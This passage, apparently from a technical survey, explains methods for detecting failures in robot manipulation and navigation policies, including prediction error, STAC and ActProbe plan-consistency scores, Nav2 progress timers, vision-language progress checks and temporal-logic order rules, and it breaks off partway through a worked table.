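Faults are hard to detect in polishing because normal polishing already produces widely varying forces. The force ranged over about 28 newtons both in a normal run and when the object was out of place. In the cable task, the range was about 7 newtons in a normal run, and a rotated plug raised it to 11. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the fault was easier to reconstruct than normal work.

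The monitor detected the missing plug almost perfectly but failed to detect the missing screw, although the two faults seem to be of the same kind. The choice of measurements may explain the difference. In the cable task, the monitor also received a measurement of how far the gripper was open, which it lacked for the screw, and a gripper closes further when it holds nothing.

The standard window was 100 samples, or a fifth of a second. For the displaced workpiece, the reported AUROC was 0.78 with 500 samples (one second) and below 0.4 with 50 or 100, so the figure in the table probably comes from the longer window. A plug that arrives in slightly the wrong place may need a full second of contact before the forces look different. A force sensor in the cup arm's wrist could detect within a fraction of a second that the gripper is lifting nothing, even if the gripper blocks the camera's view.

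### Checking a plan before the robot executes it

Because a world model takes actions as input, it can also predict the effect of actions that the robot hasn't taken yet. *MAIA* (Qiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this to warn of an anomaly before it starts. Its model predicts video and forces over the next 50 steps (1.7 seconds) from recent video and force readings and the policy's planned actions. A second network then estimates the probability of an anomaly in that period.

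The world model learns only from normal runs, but the second network needs examples of anomalies with their start and end marked. The dataset contains 2,852 recorded runs of 18 tasks that involve contact, such as inserting plugs, wiping surfaces and opening hinged objects. Annotators labelled every frame as normal or anomalous, and they marked brief anomalies even when the robot recovered.

For 46% of anomalies in the 13 tasks used in training, the system gave a warning that lasted until the anomaly began. The median lead time for these warnings was 28 steps, or 0.93 seconds. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of anomalous and normal periods classified correctly, was 0.765, where chance is 0.5. On five new tasks, after training on ten runs of each, balanced accuracy was 0.710.

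Force readings mattered more than the planned actions. Balanced accuracy on the training tasks was 0.689 with video alone, 0.665 with video and actions, and 0.765 with video, actions and force. In wiping, for example, a cloth that has lost contact with the surface may look the same on video as one pressing on it.

The researchers also used the predictions to choose between plans. At each planning step, the policy generated eight action chunks, and the robot executed the first 20 actions of the chunk with the lowest predicted risk. Over 540 trials with each method, the success rate rose from 52.6% to 61.5%, a gain of about three standard errors. Wiping improved from 46.7% to 66.7%, while insertion stayed at 63.3%.

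This could help when the cup arm is about to release the cup too early, the fault for which the time budget was negative. A world model could predict the fall while the release command is still only planned, and the arm could choose another chunk without stopping.

### Training with only the outcome of each run

Marking the start of every anomaly takes a lot of work, and annotators may disagree about when a long task began to go wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained their detector with one label per run, success or failure. At each step, a world model predicts the next encoded video from the last eight frames and the planned action chunk. A second network takes the sequence of predictions since the start of the run and outputs the probability of failure.

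Every step gets the label of its run, so many labels are misleading. If a cup run goes wrong at second 35, its first 350 frames are labelled "failure" although nothing has gone wrong yet, while similar frames from successful runs are labelled "success". A detector that scores each step separately cannot resolve this conflict, but one that takes the sequence as input can learn which later events distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

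The researchers compared both designs on the same predictions. Across four combinations of real robot and policy, the step-by-step detector had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.59, while the best sequence detector had 0.79 to 0.93. The gap was smaller in simulation, where the two scored 0.88 and 0.89 on the shortest tasks (253 steps on average) and 0.73 and 0.76 on household chores (8,557 steps on average). Each step's input covers eight frames and a plan, so even the step-by-step detector had some information about time.

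Part of the sequence detector's advantage may come from elapsed time. The detector receives each step's position in the run, and failed runs often last longer than successful ones. A detector trained on outcomes could learn to flag a step because it comes late, much as the running totals in Römer and colleagues' tests did. Scoring every run only up to the same step would test this.

Training on outcomes also requires failed runs, and how well the detector works on another policy depends on which policy produced them. A detector trained on runs of a policy called π0.5 had an AUROC of 0.94 on ACT, a different policy, but one trained on ACT had an AUROC of only 0.56 on π0.5. The researchers suggest this is because π0.5 recovers from more mistakes. If it fails to pick up a toy lion, for example, it may pick up a banana and then return for the lion. A detector trained without such recoveries may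 classify them as failures.

### Comparing a run with reference runs

An engineer can also compare the current run with recordings of successful ones, without training a predictive model. But two successful runs rarely keep the same pace. If the robot reaches the shelf two seconds later in one cup run than in another, comparing the runs second by second gives large differences even though the robot followed the same path in both.

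Dynamic time warping solves this by stretching time. It matches each moment of one run to one or more moments of the other, always moving forwards, so that the total distance between matched positions is as small as possible. Suppose the gripper's position along its path in a reference run, in steps of 10 centimetres, is:

0 1 2 3

A run at a third of the speed gives:

0 0 0 1 1 1 2 2 2 3 3 3

Each reference position matches three positions in the slow run, so the total distance is 0. A run that goes back and forth, such as 0 1 2 1 2 1 2 3, has a distance of 2, because the matching can't move backwards. The method therefore detects the retries but not the slowness.

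In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) tested a smoothed version of time warping and two methods that remove time in another way. Those two methods place points at equal distances along an object's path. If the arm carries the cup along the normal 80-centimetre route in 50 seconds instead of 5, the points are the same. A pause also leaves them unchanged, apart from sensor noise, because it adds no distance. One method then computes the average gap between the two paths being compared. The other computes the Fréchet distance, which is the largest gap when the paths are matched as closely as possible without moving backwards along either one.

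Their own best method, TPC, tracks the centre of each object in the video and removes the stretches where it stands still. It then measures how far the object is from the nearest recorded path, giving recent positions more weight, and adds a penalty when the objects' movements correlate differently from normal. They also built a model, GnnT, which uses the last 20 frames to predict the objects' positions over the next 15.

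The table gives the Matthews correlation, which is 1 when every frame is classified correctly and 0 for chance. The first set has four household tasks, and the second has table setting and sorting waste on a conveyor belt.

| Method | Household tasks | Table setting and waste |
|---|---|---|
| TPC | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Average gap between paths | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Prediction model (GnnT) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
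| Time warping | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Image-based detector (FIDeL) | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The Fréchet distance performs almost as well as TPC on the second set, but a monitor couldn't use the tested form during a run because it divides the distance travelled by the length of the whole path, which nobody knows until the run is over.

TPC's success is weaker evidence about timing than it may seem. Once the still stretches are removed, shuffling the remaining frames would change little except their weights, because neither a point's distance from a path nor the correlation between two objects' positions depends on the order of the frames. Most failures in these tests, such as a misplaced cup or waste in the wrong bin, were probably visible in the objects' positions.

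Rolland and colleagues did not separately test a run whose only fault was slowness, but the calculations imply that such a run can pass. The engineer can detect the slowness from the alignment by setting a limit on how many frames of the new run may match one frame of the reference. If ten frames match one, the arm is moving at a tenth of the normal speed.

### Where prediction fails

**Some normal events are hard to predict.** Suppose the cup arm passes an obstacle on the left in half of its normal runs and on the right in the other half, each time by 10 centimetres. Without access to the commands, a model trained to minimise its average squared error predicts the middle. Both normal routes have an error of 10 centimetres, while driving straight into the obstacle has an error of zero. Giving the model the commands removes the ambiguity about the arm, but not about how a person's hand will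 move or whether a cup will slip.

Rare normal events cause the same problem. Ward and colleagues' system raises the anomaly score when the model is uncertain. In one recording, uncertainty rose when the operator made several attempts to grab a cable and harmlessly abandoned them, probably because the training runs contained few such attempts. Beddow and colleagues divide each prediction error by the predicted standard deviation, so errors count for less where the model is unsure. This lowers the score for a harmless but unpredictable contact, but it can also hide a real fault in an unfamiliar situation. In the crane tests, the division raised average precision only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.90 with motion capture and from 0.55 to 0.59 with cameras. In ACTI, using a backward prediction to cancel such errors had brought no measurable benefit.

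Prediction error can miss wrong behaviour that is easy to predict. If the cup arm has hovered in place for the past second, the obvious prediction is that it will still be there in the next frame, and that prediction is correct 400 times in a row. A policy that carries the cup smoothly to the wrong shelf also produces no error, because action-conditioned prediction error measures only whether the arm and cup respond to each command as predicted, not whether the command made sense.

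The cable robot is a real example. Uncertainty rose before the cable fell, while the grippers still held it, but returned to normal once the cable was out of view. The robot was again moving with empty grippers, as it does at the start of a normal run. Taking the run's highest score preserves the evidence, but a monitor switched on after the drop would not detect the failure. Ward and colleagues propose using longer histories to detect failures of task progress.

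**A model can adapt to a slow drift in its own input.** When the cup arm drifts slowly off course, the history includes the drift, so a good model predicts that it will continue and the error stays near zero. The arm can then miss the cup even though every prediction was accurate. Measuring the arm's distance from a fixed reference path would reveal the drift.

Beddow and colleagues measured a similar effect in their crane study. They usually give their prediction model the crane's properties estimated from normal runs. When they gave it the current estimate instead, the average precision of the prediction error fell from 0.90 to 0.81 with motion capture and from 0.59 to 0.50 with cameras. If the current estimate reflects a weak motor, the model correctly predicts slow movement, so the weak motor no longer causes an error.

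With a fixed reference, harmless changes such as new terrain under a mobile robot can set off false alarms. The researchers suggest updating the reference from time to time, but on the cup arm that would also hide the gripper's gradual wear.

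## Comparing successive action plans to detect erratic behaviour

To catch erratic behaviour, a monitor has to check the commands themselves, because prediction error doesn't show whether a command made sense. If the cup arm's policy steers left of an obstacle, then right, then left again, the arm follows every command accurately and the prediction error stays near zero.

Action chunks make this possible without a separate model. The cup arm's policy plans 20 actions, executes 10 and then plans again, so the last 10 actions of each plan cover the same second as the first 10 of the next. The monitor can compare the two sets of actions planned for that second.

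Agia and colleagues explain that the two versions should agree in a healthy run because a policy that plans ahead implicitly predicts where the robot and the objects will be a moment later. If that prediction was right, the new plan should continue the old one. In a situation unlike the training data, the prediction is more likely to be wrong, and the plans diverge.

### Two plans that overlap

Suppose a jar stands between the cup and the shelf, and the arm can pass it on either side. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the policy plans four steps and executes only one before planning again. The table shows the gripper's planned sideways position in centimetres, with negative numbers to the left.

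| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 0 | −4 | −8 | −10 | |
| Next plan, consistent | | −4 | −9 | −10 | −6 |
| Next plan, switched | | 4 | 8 | 10 | 6 |

Both possible second plans overlap with the first at steps 2, 3 and 4. The consistent plan differs from the first by 0, 1 and 0 centimetres, for a mean squared difference of (0 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.33. The switched plan differs by 8, 16 and 20 centimetres, for a mean squared difference of (64 + 256 + 400)/3, or 240.

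When the policy makes its second plan, the gripper is still at position 0 in both cases. A single-frame detector would give both the same score, and a check on the arm's speed would find nothing either. Comparing the second plan with the first reveals the switch before the arm has turned.

A single switch isn't necessarily a fault, though. Many policies choose partly at random between equally good routes. While the arm is still far from the jar, such a policy might plan to pass it on the left at one moment and on the right the next, and the arm could still get past safely. A monitor that compares only two plans would give a high score each time this happened.

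### How STAC works

Agia and colleagues' method, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), allows for this randomness by comparing batches of plans. Each time the policy plans, it generates 32 or 256 plans from the same observation, depending on the task, and the robot executes one. STAC measures how much the new batch differs from the previous one over the time steps that both cover.

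The researchers tried several distances between batches. One of them, the maximum mean discrepancy, starts from a measure of how similar two plans x and y are:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / β)

The similarity is 1 for identical plans and close to 0 for very different ones, and the constant β sets how quickly it falls. If a and a′ are plans from the old batch, and b and b′ are plans from the new one, the distance between the batches is:

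D = mean of k(a, a′) + mean of k(b, b′) − 2 × mean of k(a, b)

When the two batches are alike, plans from different batches are as similar as plans from the same batch, so D is close to 0.

In the jar example, suppose two plans have a similarity of 1 if they pass on the same side and 0 otherwise. If a share p of the old plans and a share q of the new plans pass on the left, the formula reduces to D = 2(p − q)².

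| Old batch | New batch | D |
|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 2 |

A policy that is evenly split both times scores 0, whichever plan the robot executes. Settling on one side adds 0.5 once, while each switch between sides adds 2.

The first row also shows a weakness of STAC, which compares the batches without accounting for which plan the robot executed. If the policy stayed evenly split at every step, the arm could zigzag in front of the jar while D remained at 0. This should be uncommon, since a small movement to the left usually makes the left-hand route the better choice at the next step.

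STAC adds up the distances from the start of the run. After j comparisons, the score is:

η = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_j

The alarm sounds when η passes a threshold chosen so that about 95% of calibration runs finish below it. The distances are never negative, so the total never falls, and a run that finishes below the threshold can't have passed it earlier.

### Why the running sum catches jitter

A jittery policy may produce distances only slightly larger than usual, but throughout the run. Suppose the cup arm replans once a second, which gives 59 comparisons per run. In healthy runs the distances are independent, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A jittery policy raises the mean to 0.14.

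If the monitor tested each distance separately, the limit would have to be about 0.26 to keep false alarms to 5% of runs, and a jittery run would have only a 0.44 probability of exceeding it at least once. Testing the sum of the distances detects jittery runs much more reliably. A healthy run finishes with a total of about 5.9, give or take 0.4, so the threshold is about 6.5. A jittery run would reach a total of about 8.3, so it is almost certain to pass the threshold.

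However, it doesn't pass until about the 47th comparison, which is late in a 60-second run. By the approximation used earlier, a CUSUM with the same false alarm rate would need only about 15. The plain sum also partly measures elapsed time, like the running totals that Römer and colleagues tested, so a slow but healthy run could set off the alarm.

### Results on PushT and Close Box

The researchers tested STAC on diffusion policies, which produce a plan by removing noise from random numbers in many small steps. In PushT, a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, which it can do in many ways. The test runs used blocks with sizes and proportions that weren't in the policy's training data. STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90%.

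Another score, which measured how widely the plans varied at a single moment, did poorly because the plans also varied widely in successful runs. A detector that compared observations with those from successful runs did well. The researchers attributed this to the task, in which unfamiliar observations and failure happened to occur together.

STAC caught fewer failures when the robot replanned more often. The policy planned 16 actions at a time, and STAC caught 95% of failures when the robot executed eight of them before replanning, 78% when it executed four and 61% when it executed two. The paper's explanation is that little changes within two steps, so even a failing policy produces similar plans. An engineer who makes the cup arm replan more often to improve its reactions could therefore weaken this kind of monitor. Comparing each plan with one from a second earlier, instead of the one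 just before it, might avoid the problem.

In the Close Box task, two simulated mobile arms have 24 seconds to fold down the three lids of a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The researchers calibrated every detector on 50 successful runs with familiar boxes.

| Score | Failures caught | Successes passed, familiar boxes | Successes passed, unfamiliar boxes | Overall accuracy |
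|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 99% | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Error in rebuilding the new plan from the old observation | 92% | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| Policy's training error on its own plans | 100% | 90% | 94% | 94% |
| Distance from the old plan to the closest new one | 100% | 97% | 27% | 85% |
| Image similarity (two encoders) | 100% | 95% | 0% | 79% |
| Spread of the plans at one moment | 26% | 94% | 100% | 72% |

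The image-similarity detectors flagged every successful run with an unfamiliar box, because the box looks unusual in every frame whether or not the arms close it. The running sum, which all the methods used, probably made this worse, since a box that looks slightly odd adds a little to the total at every step. STAC passed 93% of such runs because its score depends on how the policy responds to the box.

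On Close Box, STAC leads the next two methods by only one or two percentage points. One of them, the policy's training error, uses plans from a single moment, so this result doesn't prove that a monitor must compare plans over time. The stronger argument for STAC is that it did well on both tasks, while the other two methods did worse on PushT, where the policy had more routes to choose from.

The length of the failed runs alone can't explain STAC's result, because measuring the spread of the plans with the same running sum caught only 26% of failures.

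On a real mobile arm that had to push a chair under a table, STAC caught 8 of 10 failed runs and raised a false alarm in 1 of 10 successful ones. Measuring the spread of the plans caught 6 of the failed runs, with the same number of false alarms.

Two details of the calibration would also apply to the cup arm. The researchers removed successful runs that contained jitter so that the monitor wouldn't learn to treat jitter as normal. They also tried calibrating on the human demonstrations used to train the policy, which would have made extra runs unnecessary, but this produced many more false alarms. A policy moves less accurately than the demonstrations it learned from, so the monitor flagged even successful runs.

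### STAC on newer policies

STAC was introduced in 2024 with a separate, fairly small policy trained for each task. Many robots now use much larger vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction. Generating the dozens of plans STAC needs at every step takes too long with these policies, and its accuracy has been uneven.

Seligmann and colleagues re-tested STAC with 32 plans per step. This was too slow to run live, so they scored recorded runs, using the area under the precision-recall curve. With one policy, STAC scored 0.98 on a task with cups and 0.18 on a task with a drawer. With a larger policy, it scored 0.61 on the cups and 0.72 on the drawer. An engineer therefore couldn't predict from the task alone whether STAC would work.

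*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) tested STAC on a real arm that stacked bowls and put a toy brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects in the background. It also tested ACE, a measure of how widely the plans spread, which Römer and colleagues introduced in 2025. The paper's own method measures how much two slightly different copies of a policy disagree at the same moment. The version that needs the least computation, which creates the second copy by adding noise to the first, had a balanced accuracy of 68%. This was 14 to 25 percentage points higher than STAC and ACE, which were therefore close to the 50% expected by chance.

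One possible reason is that large policies tend to act confidently in unfamiliar situations. If almost every plan in a batch is the same wrong plan, successive batches hardly differ and STAC has little to detect. Two copies of the policy may still disagree, because their training didn't determine what to do there.

Other researchers also compare overlapping plans, but without the batches. *Rewind-IL* (2026) uses the discrepancy between successive chunks as a warning that takes little compute, then returns the robot to an earlier checkpoint to try again. Seligmann and colleagues' monitor, VLA-FAIL, also compares single plans. *Looking Back to Move Forward* (2026) applies a similar idea before the robot moves. It generates several candidate chunks, judges how well each continues the recent observations and actions, and executes the best one.

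### ActProbe

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that uses only the plans the policy has already produced. It doesn't need camera images, extra plans or access to the policy's internals.

The first of its two signals is the mean squared difference between overlapping actions. If two successive plans overlap by n actions, each consisting of d numbers, then:

consistency error = (1 / nd) Σ ‖old action − new action‖²

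This is the quantity calculated for the jar, where n was 3 and d was 1. The second signal is the overall size of the current plan:

plan size = √(Σ ‖action‖²)

If the actions are movements, a plan of four 1-centimetre movements has a size of 2, and one of four 3-centimetre movements has a size of 6. The researchers included plan size because normal progress usually consists of small, smooth movements, while oversized corrections often come before a failure.

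Each time the policy produces a plan, ActProbe feeds both signals and the share of the time limit that has passed into an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. Recurrent networks carry a summary of earlier inputs forward from step to step, and an LSTM learns what to keep in that summary and what to discard. A second small network receives the summary, as well as the current values directly, and outputs the probability that the run will fail.

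The summary captures a slow increase in disagreement, while the direct path keeps a sudden jump from getting lost among earlier normal values. An encoded description of the task sets the network's initial memory, so the same consistency error can count as normal in one task and suspicious in another. The detector raises an alarm when the highest probability so far passes a threshold. It has about 24,000 parameters and takes about 3 milliseconds per plan, well within the cup arm's time limit.

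Unlike STAC, ActProbe has to learn from failed runs as well as successful ones. The researchers used up to 50 simulated runs per task and labelled every step with the outcome of its run, as Zhang and colleagues did. *FailureSpot* (2026) argues that such labels blur the distinction between normal and failing behaviour. Huang and colleagues compared them with labels that rose gradually during a failed run and found that neither kind was consistently better.

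ActProbe was tested on five combinations of policy and simulated environment to measure how well it separated failed runs from successful ones using only the first quarter of each run. Its average AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.711 for SAFE-MLP, the best rival overall, which uses the policy's internal features. The gap was wider on tasks absent from the training data, where ActProbe scored 0.738 and SAFE-MLP scored 0.648. A version of STAC that compares single plans averaged 0.69 on the seven tests where it could run, and ActProbe averaged 0.76 on the same tests.

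Results from later in a run look much better but are harder to interpret. For one policy on unseen tasks, AUROC rose from 0.733 after a quarter of the run to 0.987 for the whole run. Like Zhang and colleagues' detector, ActProbe receives the elapsed time, so late in a run it may have identified many failures by how long the run had lasted.

### How much memory adds

The researchers compared three versions of the detector on one policy to measure how much memory contributes. The table gives AUROC for the first quarter of the run, averaged over three training runs.

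| Version | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.643 | 0.705 |
| Memory only | 0.681 | 0.696 |
| Memory and direct path (ActProbe) | 0.697 | 0.721 |

On seen tasks, memory accounts for most of the improvement from 0.643 to 0.697. On unseen tasks, memory alone made the result slightly worse, and the full design gained only 0.016 over the version without it. With seven unseen tasks, a difference that small could be due to chance. The network may have learned how disagreement typically develops in the training tasks, which would help less on new tasks with different timing.

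The version without memory still compares two successive plans, so the table measures the value of a longer history but not how much the basic comparison contributes.

The same experiment bears on whether a monitor needs batches of plans. When the researchers replaced the overlap between successive plans with disagreement among extra plans, the version without memory scored 0.625 on seen tasks and 0.682 on unseen ones, slightly worse than with the overlap. Agia and colleagues, by contrast, had found that measuring the distance from the old plan to the closest new one led to far more false alarms than comparing batches. Training may explain the difference, because a detector trained on both successes and failures can learn how much disagreement is harmless. The policies and tasks also differed, so an engineer with recorded failures would do best to try the overlap first, which needs no extra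 plans, and check its false alarms.

### ActProbe on a real robot

Huang and colleagues then applied the detector to recordings of a real humanoid robot picking up a pear and a milk carton. They had trained the detector and set its threshold entirely in simulation, on a different kind of robot. They counted the detector as correct if it raised an alarm on a failed run or raised none on a successful one.

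| Task | ActProbe | Single-plan STAC | SAFE-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pear | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Milk carton | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

ActProbe did better than the other methods, but these are poor results. The better of two trivial monitors, one that always raises an alarm and one that never does, would get at least 6 of 12 right whatever the mix of successes and failures.

A score of 0 out of 12 is also too low for random guessing, which suggests that the threshold was badly wrong for the new robot. If every trial had failed, for example, a detector with too high a threshold would have raised no alarms and been wrong every time. Successful runs recorded on the real robot might fix much of this by showing how much disagreement is normal there.

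The detector was more useful for training policies in simulation, where the only harm from a false alarm is an abandoned run. Stopping runs that ActProbe predicted would fail let a policy reach the usual final success rate with 2.9 times fewer simulated steps. Part of that reduction came from a separate change, starting a new run immediately after each success.

### When the comparison fails

**Some policies have no overlapping plans.** OpenVLA, a widely used vision-language-action policy, produces one action at a time. ActProbe then compares each action with the previous one, as *VLA-Scope* (2026) also describes. This measures how abruptly the robot's commands change, so a sharp but necessary turn may look like jitter. ActProbe still had an AUROC of 0.738 on unseen tasks with OpenVLA, so abrupt changes carry some information about failure. Plans also don't overlap if a robot executes each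 one in full before making another. In that case, the engineer can have the policy plan more often and use the extra plans only for monitoring.

**A good policy sometimes has to change its plan.** If someone moves the cup while the arm is reaching for it, the next plan should differ from the last. Adding up or averaging the disagreement between successive plans lets the monitor tolerate an occasional change. But if people often move objects near the arm, the calibration runs need to include those interruptions. Otherwise the monitor will raise alarms when the policy is reacting correctly.

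**The comparison may miss erratic gripper commands.** Agia and colleagues excluded commands to open or close the gripper because on-off values make the distances between plans less reliable. Without those commands, a cup arm whose plans alternated between holding and releasing the cup would look consistent as long as the planned movements agreed. The engineer would need a separate check on the gripper, such as how often its commands switch between open and close.

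**Comparing successive plans can miss a policy that is consistently wrong.** When an arm hovers over the cup or carries it smoothly to the wrong shelf, each plan continues the last, so the failure can escape this comparison just as it escapes prediction error. In tests designed to produce mostly this kind of failure, STAC caught only 44% of failures. It caught 65% on Close Box but only 12% on a task in which two arms had to cover an object with a cloth. In the cloth task, the policy typically let go of the cloth before reaching the object, and its successive plans were consistent in this mistake. Agia and colleagues therefore ran STAC alongside a vision-language model that checks video of the run for progress.

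## Checking progress and the order of steps

A policy that is consistently wrong can keep prediction error low and still produce plans that agree with one another. To catch it, the monitor has to compare the run with the task, for example by checking whether the robot is getting closer to finishing and whether it has done the steps in the right order.

### Progress timers

The simplest progress check is a timer that sounds an alarm if the robot hasn't moved a set distance in a set time. Nav2, the navigation software for robots that run on the open-source framework ROS 2, uses such a timer by default, according to its *Controller Server* documentation. The default settings in *simple_progress_checker.cpp* are 0.5 metres and 10 seconds.

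The checker stores one position and one time. As soon as the robot is more than 0.5 metres in a straight line from the stored position, the checker replaces both with the current position and time. If more than 10 seconds pass without an update, the check fails. The robot therefore has to average at least 5 centimetres per second. A robot that waits 12 seconds for somebody to leave a doorway fails the check although nothing is wrong.

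This timer misses a robot that drives in a large enough circle. A mobile robot driving at half a metre per second around a circle with a radius of 1 metre gets 0.5 metres away from the stored position about once a second. The timer restarts each time, so the robot can circle until its battery runs out. The timer does catch a robot on a circle 40 centimetres across, because no two points on that circle are more than 40 centimetres apart.

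Raising the required distance to 2.5 metres would catch the larger circle too, but a robot would then have to average 25 centimetres per second to pass. Allowing 50 seconds instead of 10 would restore the old minimum speed, but the alarm would come much later.

Robots do move like this in practice. In the forum post *[Nav2] Feedback Required*, a Nav2 maintainer describes robots that have two routes of nearly equal length to the goal. The planner recalculates so often that it keeps switching between them, and the robot repeatedly stops, turns round and sets off the other way. If each leg is longer than half a metre, the timer restarts every time. To address the cause, the maintainer proposed recalculating only every 15 seconds, later reduced to 10, unless something blocks the current route. This change doesn't make the monitor any better at detecting the behaviour.

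A variant, Nav2's *PoseProgressChecker*, also counts a turn of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) as progress. This prevents false alarms when a robot has to turn on the spot, but a robot that spins in place forever will also pass the check.

### Distance to the goal

The repair is to measure progress towards the goal instead of movement. The monitor stores the shortest distance to the goal so far, and restarts the timer only when the robot beats that record by some margin:

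restart if d_t < d_best − margin

Here d_t is the current distance and d_best is the record. The margin should be larger than the sensor noise, or random errors will occasionally set a new record.

Suppose the centre of the robot's circle is 5 metres from the goal, so the robot's distance from the goal varies between 4 and 6 metres. If it starts at the far side, it reaches 4 metres after about 6 seconds and never gets closer, so a 10-second timer sounds at about second 16. The monitor has to compare each distance with the closest distance so far, because if it compared each one only with the previous one, the robot would appear to make progress for half of every lap.

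Nav2's *AdaptiveToleranceGoalChecker* uses a similar test to decide whether a robot has reached its goal, not to raise an alarm. If the robot is within 25 centimetres of the goal and gets no closer for 15 control cycles in a row (three-quarters of a second at the default rate), the software accepts that position as the goal. The test doesn't apply to a robot circling several metres away.

Straight-line distance causes false alarms when the robot has to take a detour. If the goal is 3 metres away behind a wall and the only route is 15 metres long, a healthy robot may spend most of the drive farther from the goal than when it started. The remaining length of the planned route is a better measure because it shrinks throughout a normal detour. It would also reveal the robot that keeps switching between two corridors. If both routes are 20 metres long and the robot drives 2 metres down one before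 turning back, the shortest remaining length it reaches stays at 18 metres.

This measure needs an exception for blocked routes. If the planner has to route around a locked door, the remaining distance may jump from 5 metres to 20, and the robot would have to drive 15 metres before it could set a new record. The engineer can clear the record when this happens, but clearing it after every change of plan would let the dithering robot pass the check again.

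The cup arm needs a different distance measure for each stage. The monitor can measure from the gripper to the cup before the grasp, and from the cup to the shelf afterwards. In a retry loop, neither distance improves further after the first attempt, because the gripper has already reached the cup and the cup stays on the table. A movement timer scaled down to 5 centimetres would miss the loop, since the gripper rises by more than that between attempts.

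The engineer can set the time limit by finding the longest gap between two records in the calibration runs and adding a margin. For the cup arm, 20 seconds would leave room for three six-second attempts. The same timer catches an arm that hovers over the cup and, if the engineer has specified the right shelf, an arm that carries the cup to the wrong one.

### Judging progress from video

For some tasks, such as folding a cloth or tidying a table, it's hard to define a distance, or any other number, that shrinks steadily as the robot works. Agia and colleagues use a vision-language model for these tasks. Their complete monitor, Sentinel, runs the model in parallel with STAC, which checks whether successive plans agree.

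The model receives a description of the task, the images recorded so far (about one per second), the elapsed time and the time limit. The instructions tell it to write its own questions about how the robot and the objects have moved, answer them, compare the progress with the time left, and finish with either "ok" or "failure". The times matter because a slow robot and a stuck one can look much the same halfway through a run. In the experiments, the monitor queried the model twice per run.

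To measure what the video contributed, the researchers also tested the model with only the latest image and nearly the same instructions. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, on closing a box with three lids.

| Input to GPT-4o | Failures caught | Successes passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest image | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| Video so far | 77% | 91% | 87% |

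With a single image, GPT-4o flagged every run, so its accuracy of 29% is the share of runs that failed. With video, it passed 91% of the successful runs. Even this large difference doesn't prove that the task requires memory, because a person could probably tell from one photograph whether a box is closed, and GPT-4o may have had trouble with single simulated images.

The alarms also came late, after 21 seconds on average in a task with a 24-second limit. A plain timeout with a way to recognise a closed box would have caught every failure at 24 seconds, only about three seconds later.

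Most failures in that test were erratic movements, which are hard to make out on video. In the tests where the policy mostly failed by making no progress, Sentinel caught 93% of failures, compared with 44% for STAC alone, but raised false alarms by 7%. For one of the two tasks, covering an object with a cloth, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet three differently worded prompts and took a majority vote of its answers. One prompt included a video of a successful run, and another included pictures of the finished task.

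On the real arm that pushed a chair under a table, the researchers tested 10 failed and 10 successful runs.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o with video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Sentinel (both) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

GPT-4o did better here than in simulation, perhaps because real photographs resemble its training data more closely. But ten failures are too few to establish a detection rate. A monitor that catches only 75% of failures would catch all ten in about one of every 18 such tests.

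Both models are now several generations old, so a current one would probably judge the videos better, but it would still need a clear description of the task. The description of the box task specified which lids the robots should close first and that they should push the lids, not grasp them.

### Rules about order

A progress measure won't reveal that the cup arm has skipped the barcode reader. If anything, skipping it makes the run look better, because the cup reaches the shelf sooner. The engineer needs a rule about the order of steps and a program that checks for violations during the run.

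Linear temporal logic is a common notation for such rules. It starts from statements that are either true or false at each step. For the cup arm, let *grasp* be true at the step when the gripper closes on the cup, and let *shelf* be true whenever the cup is on the shelf. Two useful rules are:

never on the shelf before grasped: ¬shelf W grasp

eventually placed: F shelf

The sign ¬ means "not". W stands for "weak until", so the first rule requires the cup to stay off the shelf until the grasp happens, or for the whole run if the grasp never happens. F means "now or at some later step".

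To check the first rule, the monitor needs to store only one bit, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 at the first grasp. If the cup is on the shelf while the bit is still 0, something is wrong. Somebody else may have put it there, or the camera software may have mistaken another cup for this one. Replacing *grasp* with *scan*, which is true when the barcode reader registers the cup, gives a rule that detects when the robot skips the reader and also needs only one bit.

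A fixed window is a poor substitute for the bit, because a grasp older than the window is no longer in the monitor's data. If the monitor sounds an alarm whenever the window contains no grasp, it will interrupt correct runs, but if it stays silent, it will miss real violations.

The second rule has a different weakness, which is that no finite recording can ever break it. If the cup isn't on the shelf after 600 frames, it might still arrive in frame 601. The monitor can confirm success but can never report failure, so an arm that retries for ever would never set off the alarm. Adding a deadline solves this:

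placed within nine steps: F≤9 shelf

Suppose the monitor checks the rules every six seconds, so a 60-second run has ten steps. In the run below, the arm grasps the cup at step 3 but moves so slowly that the cup reaches the shelf only at step 10. The last column shows the result of checking the order rule when the monitor has only the latest four steps.

| Step | Grasp | Shelf | Stored bit | Order rule | Deadline rule | Order rule, four-step window |
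|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 0 | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | no | no | 0 | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 3 | yes | no | 1 | kept | undecided | kept |
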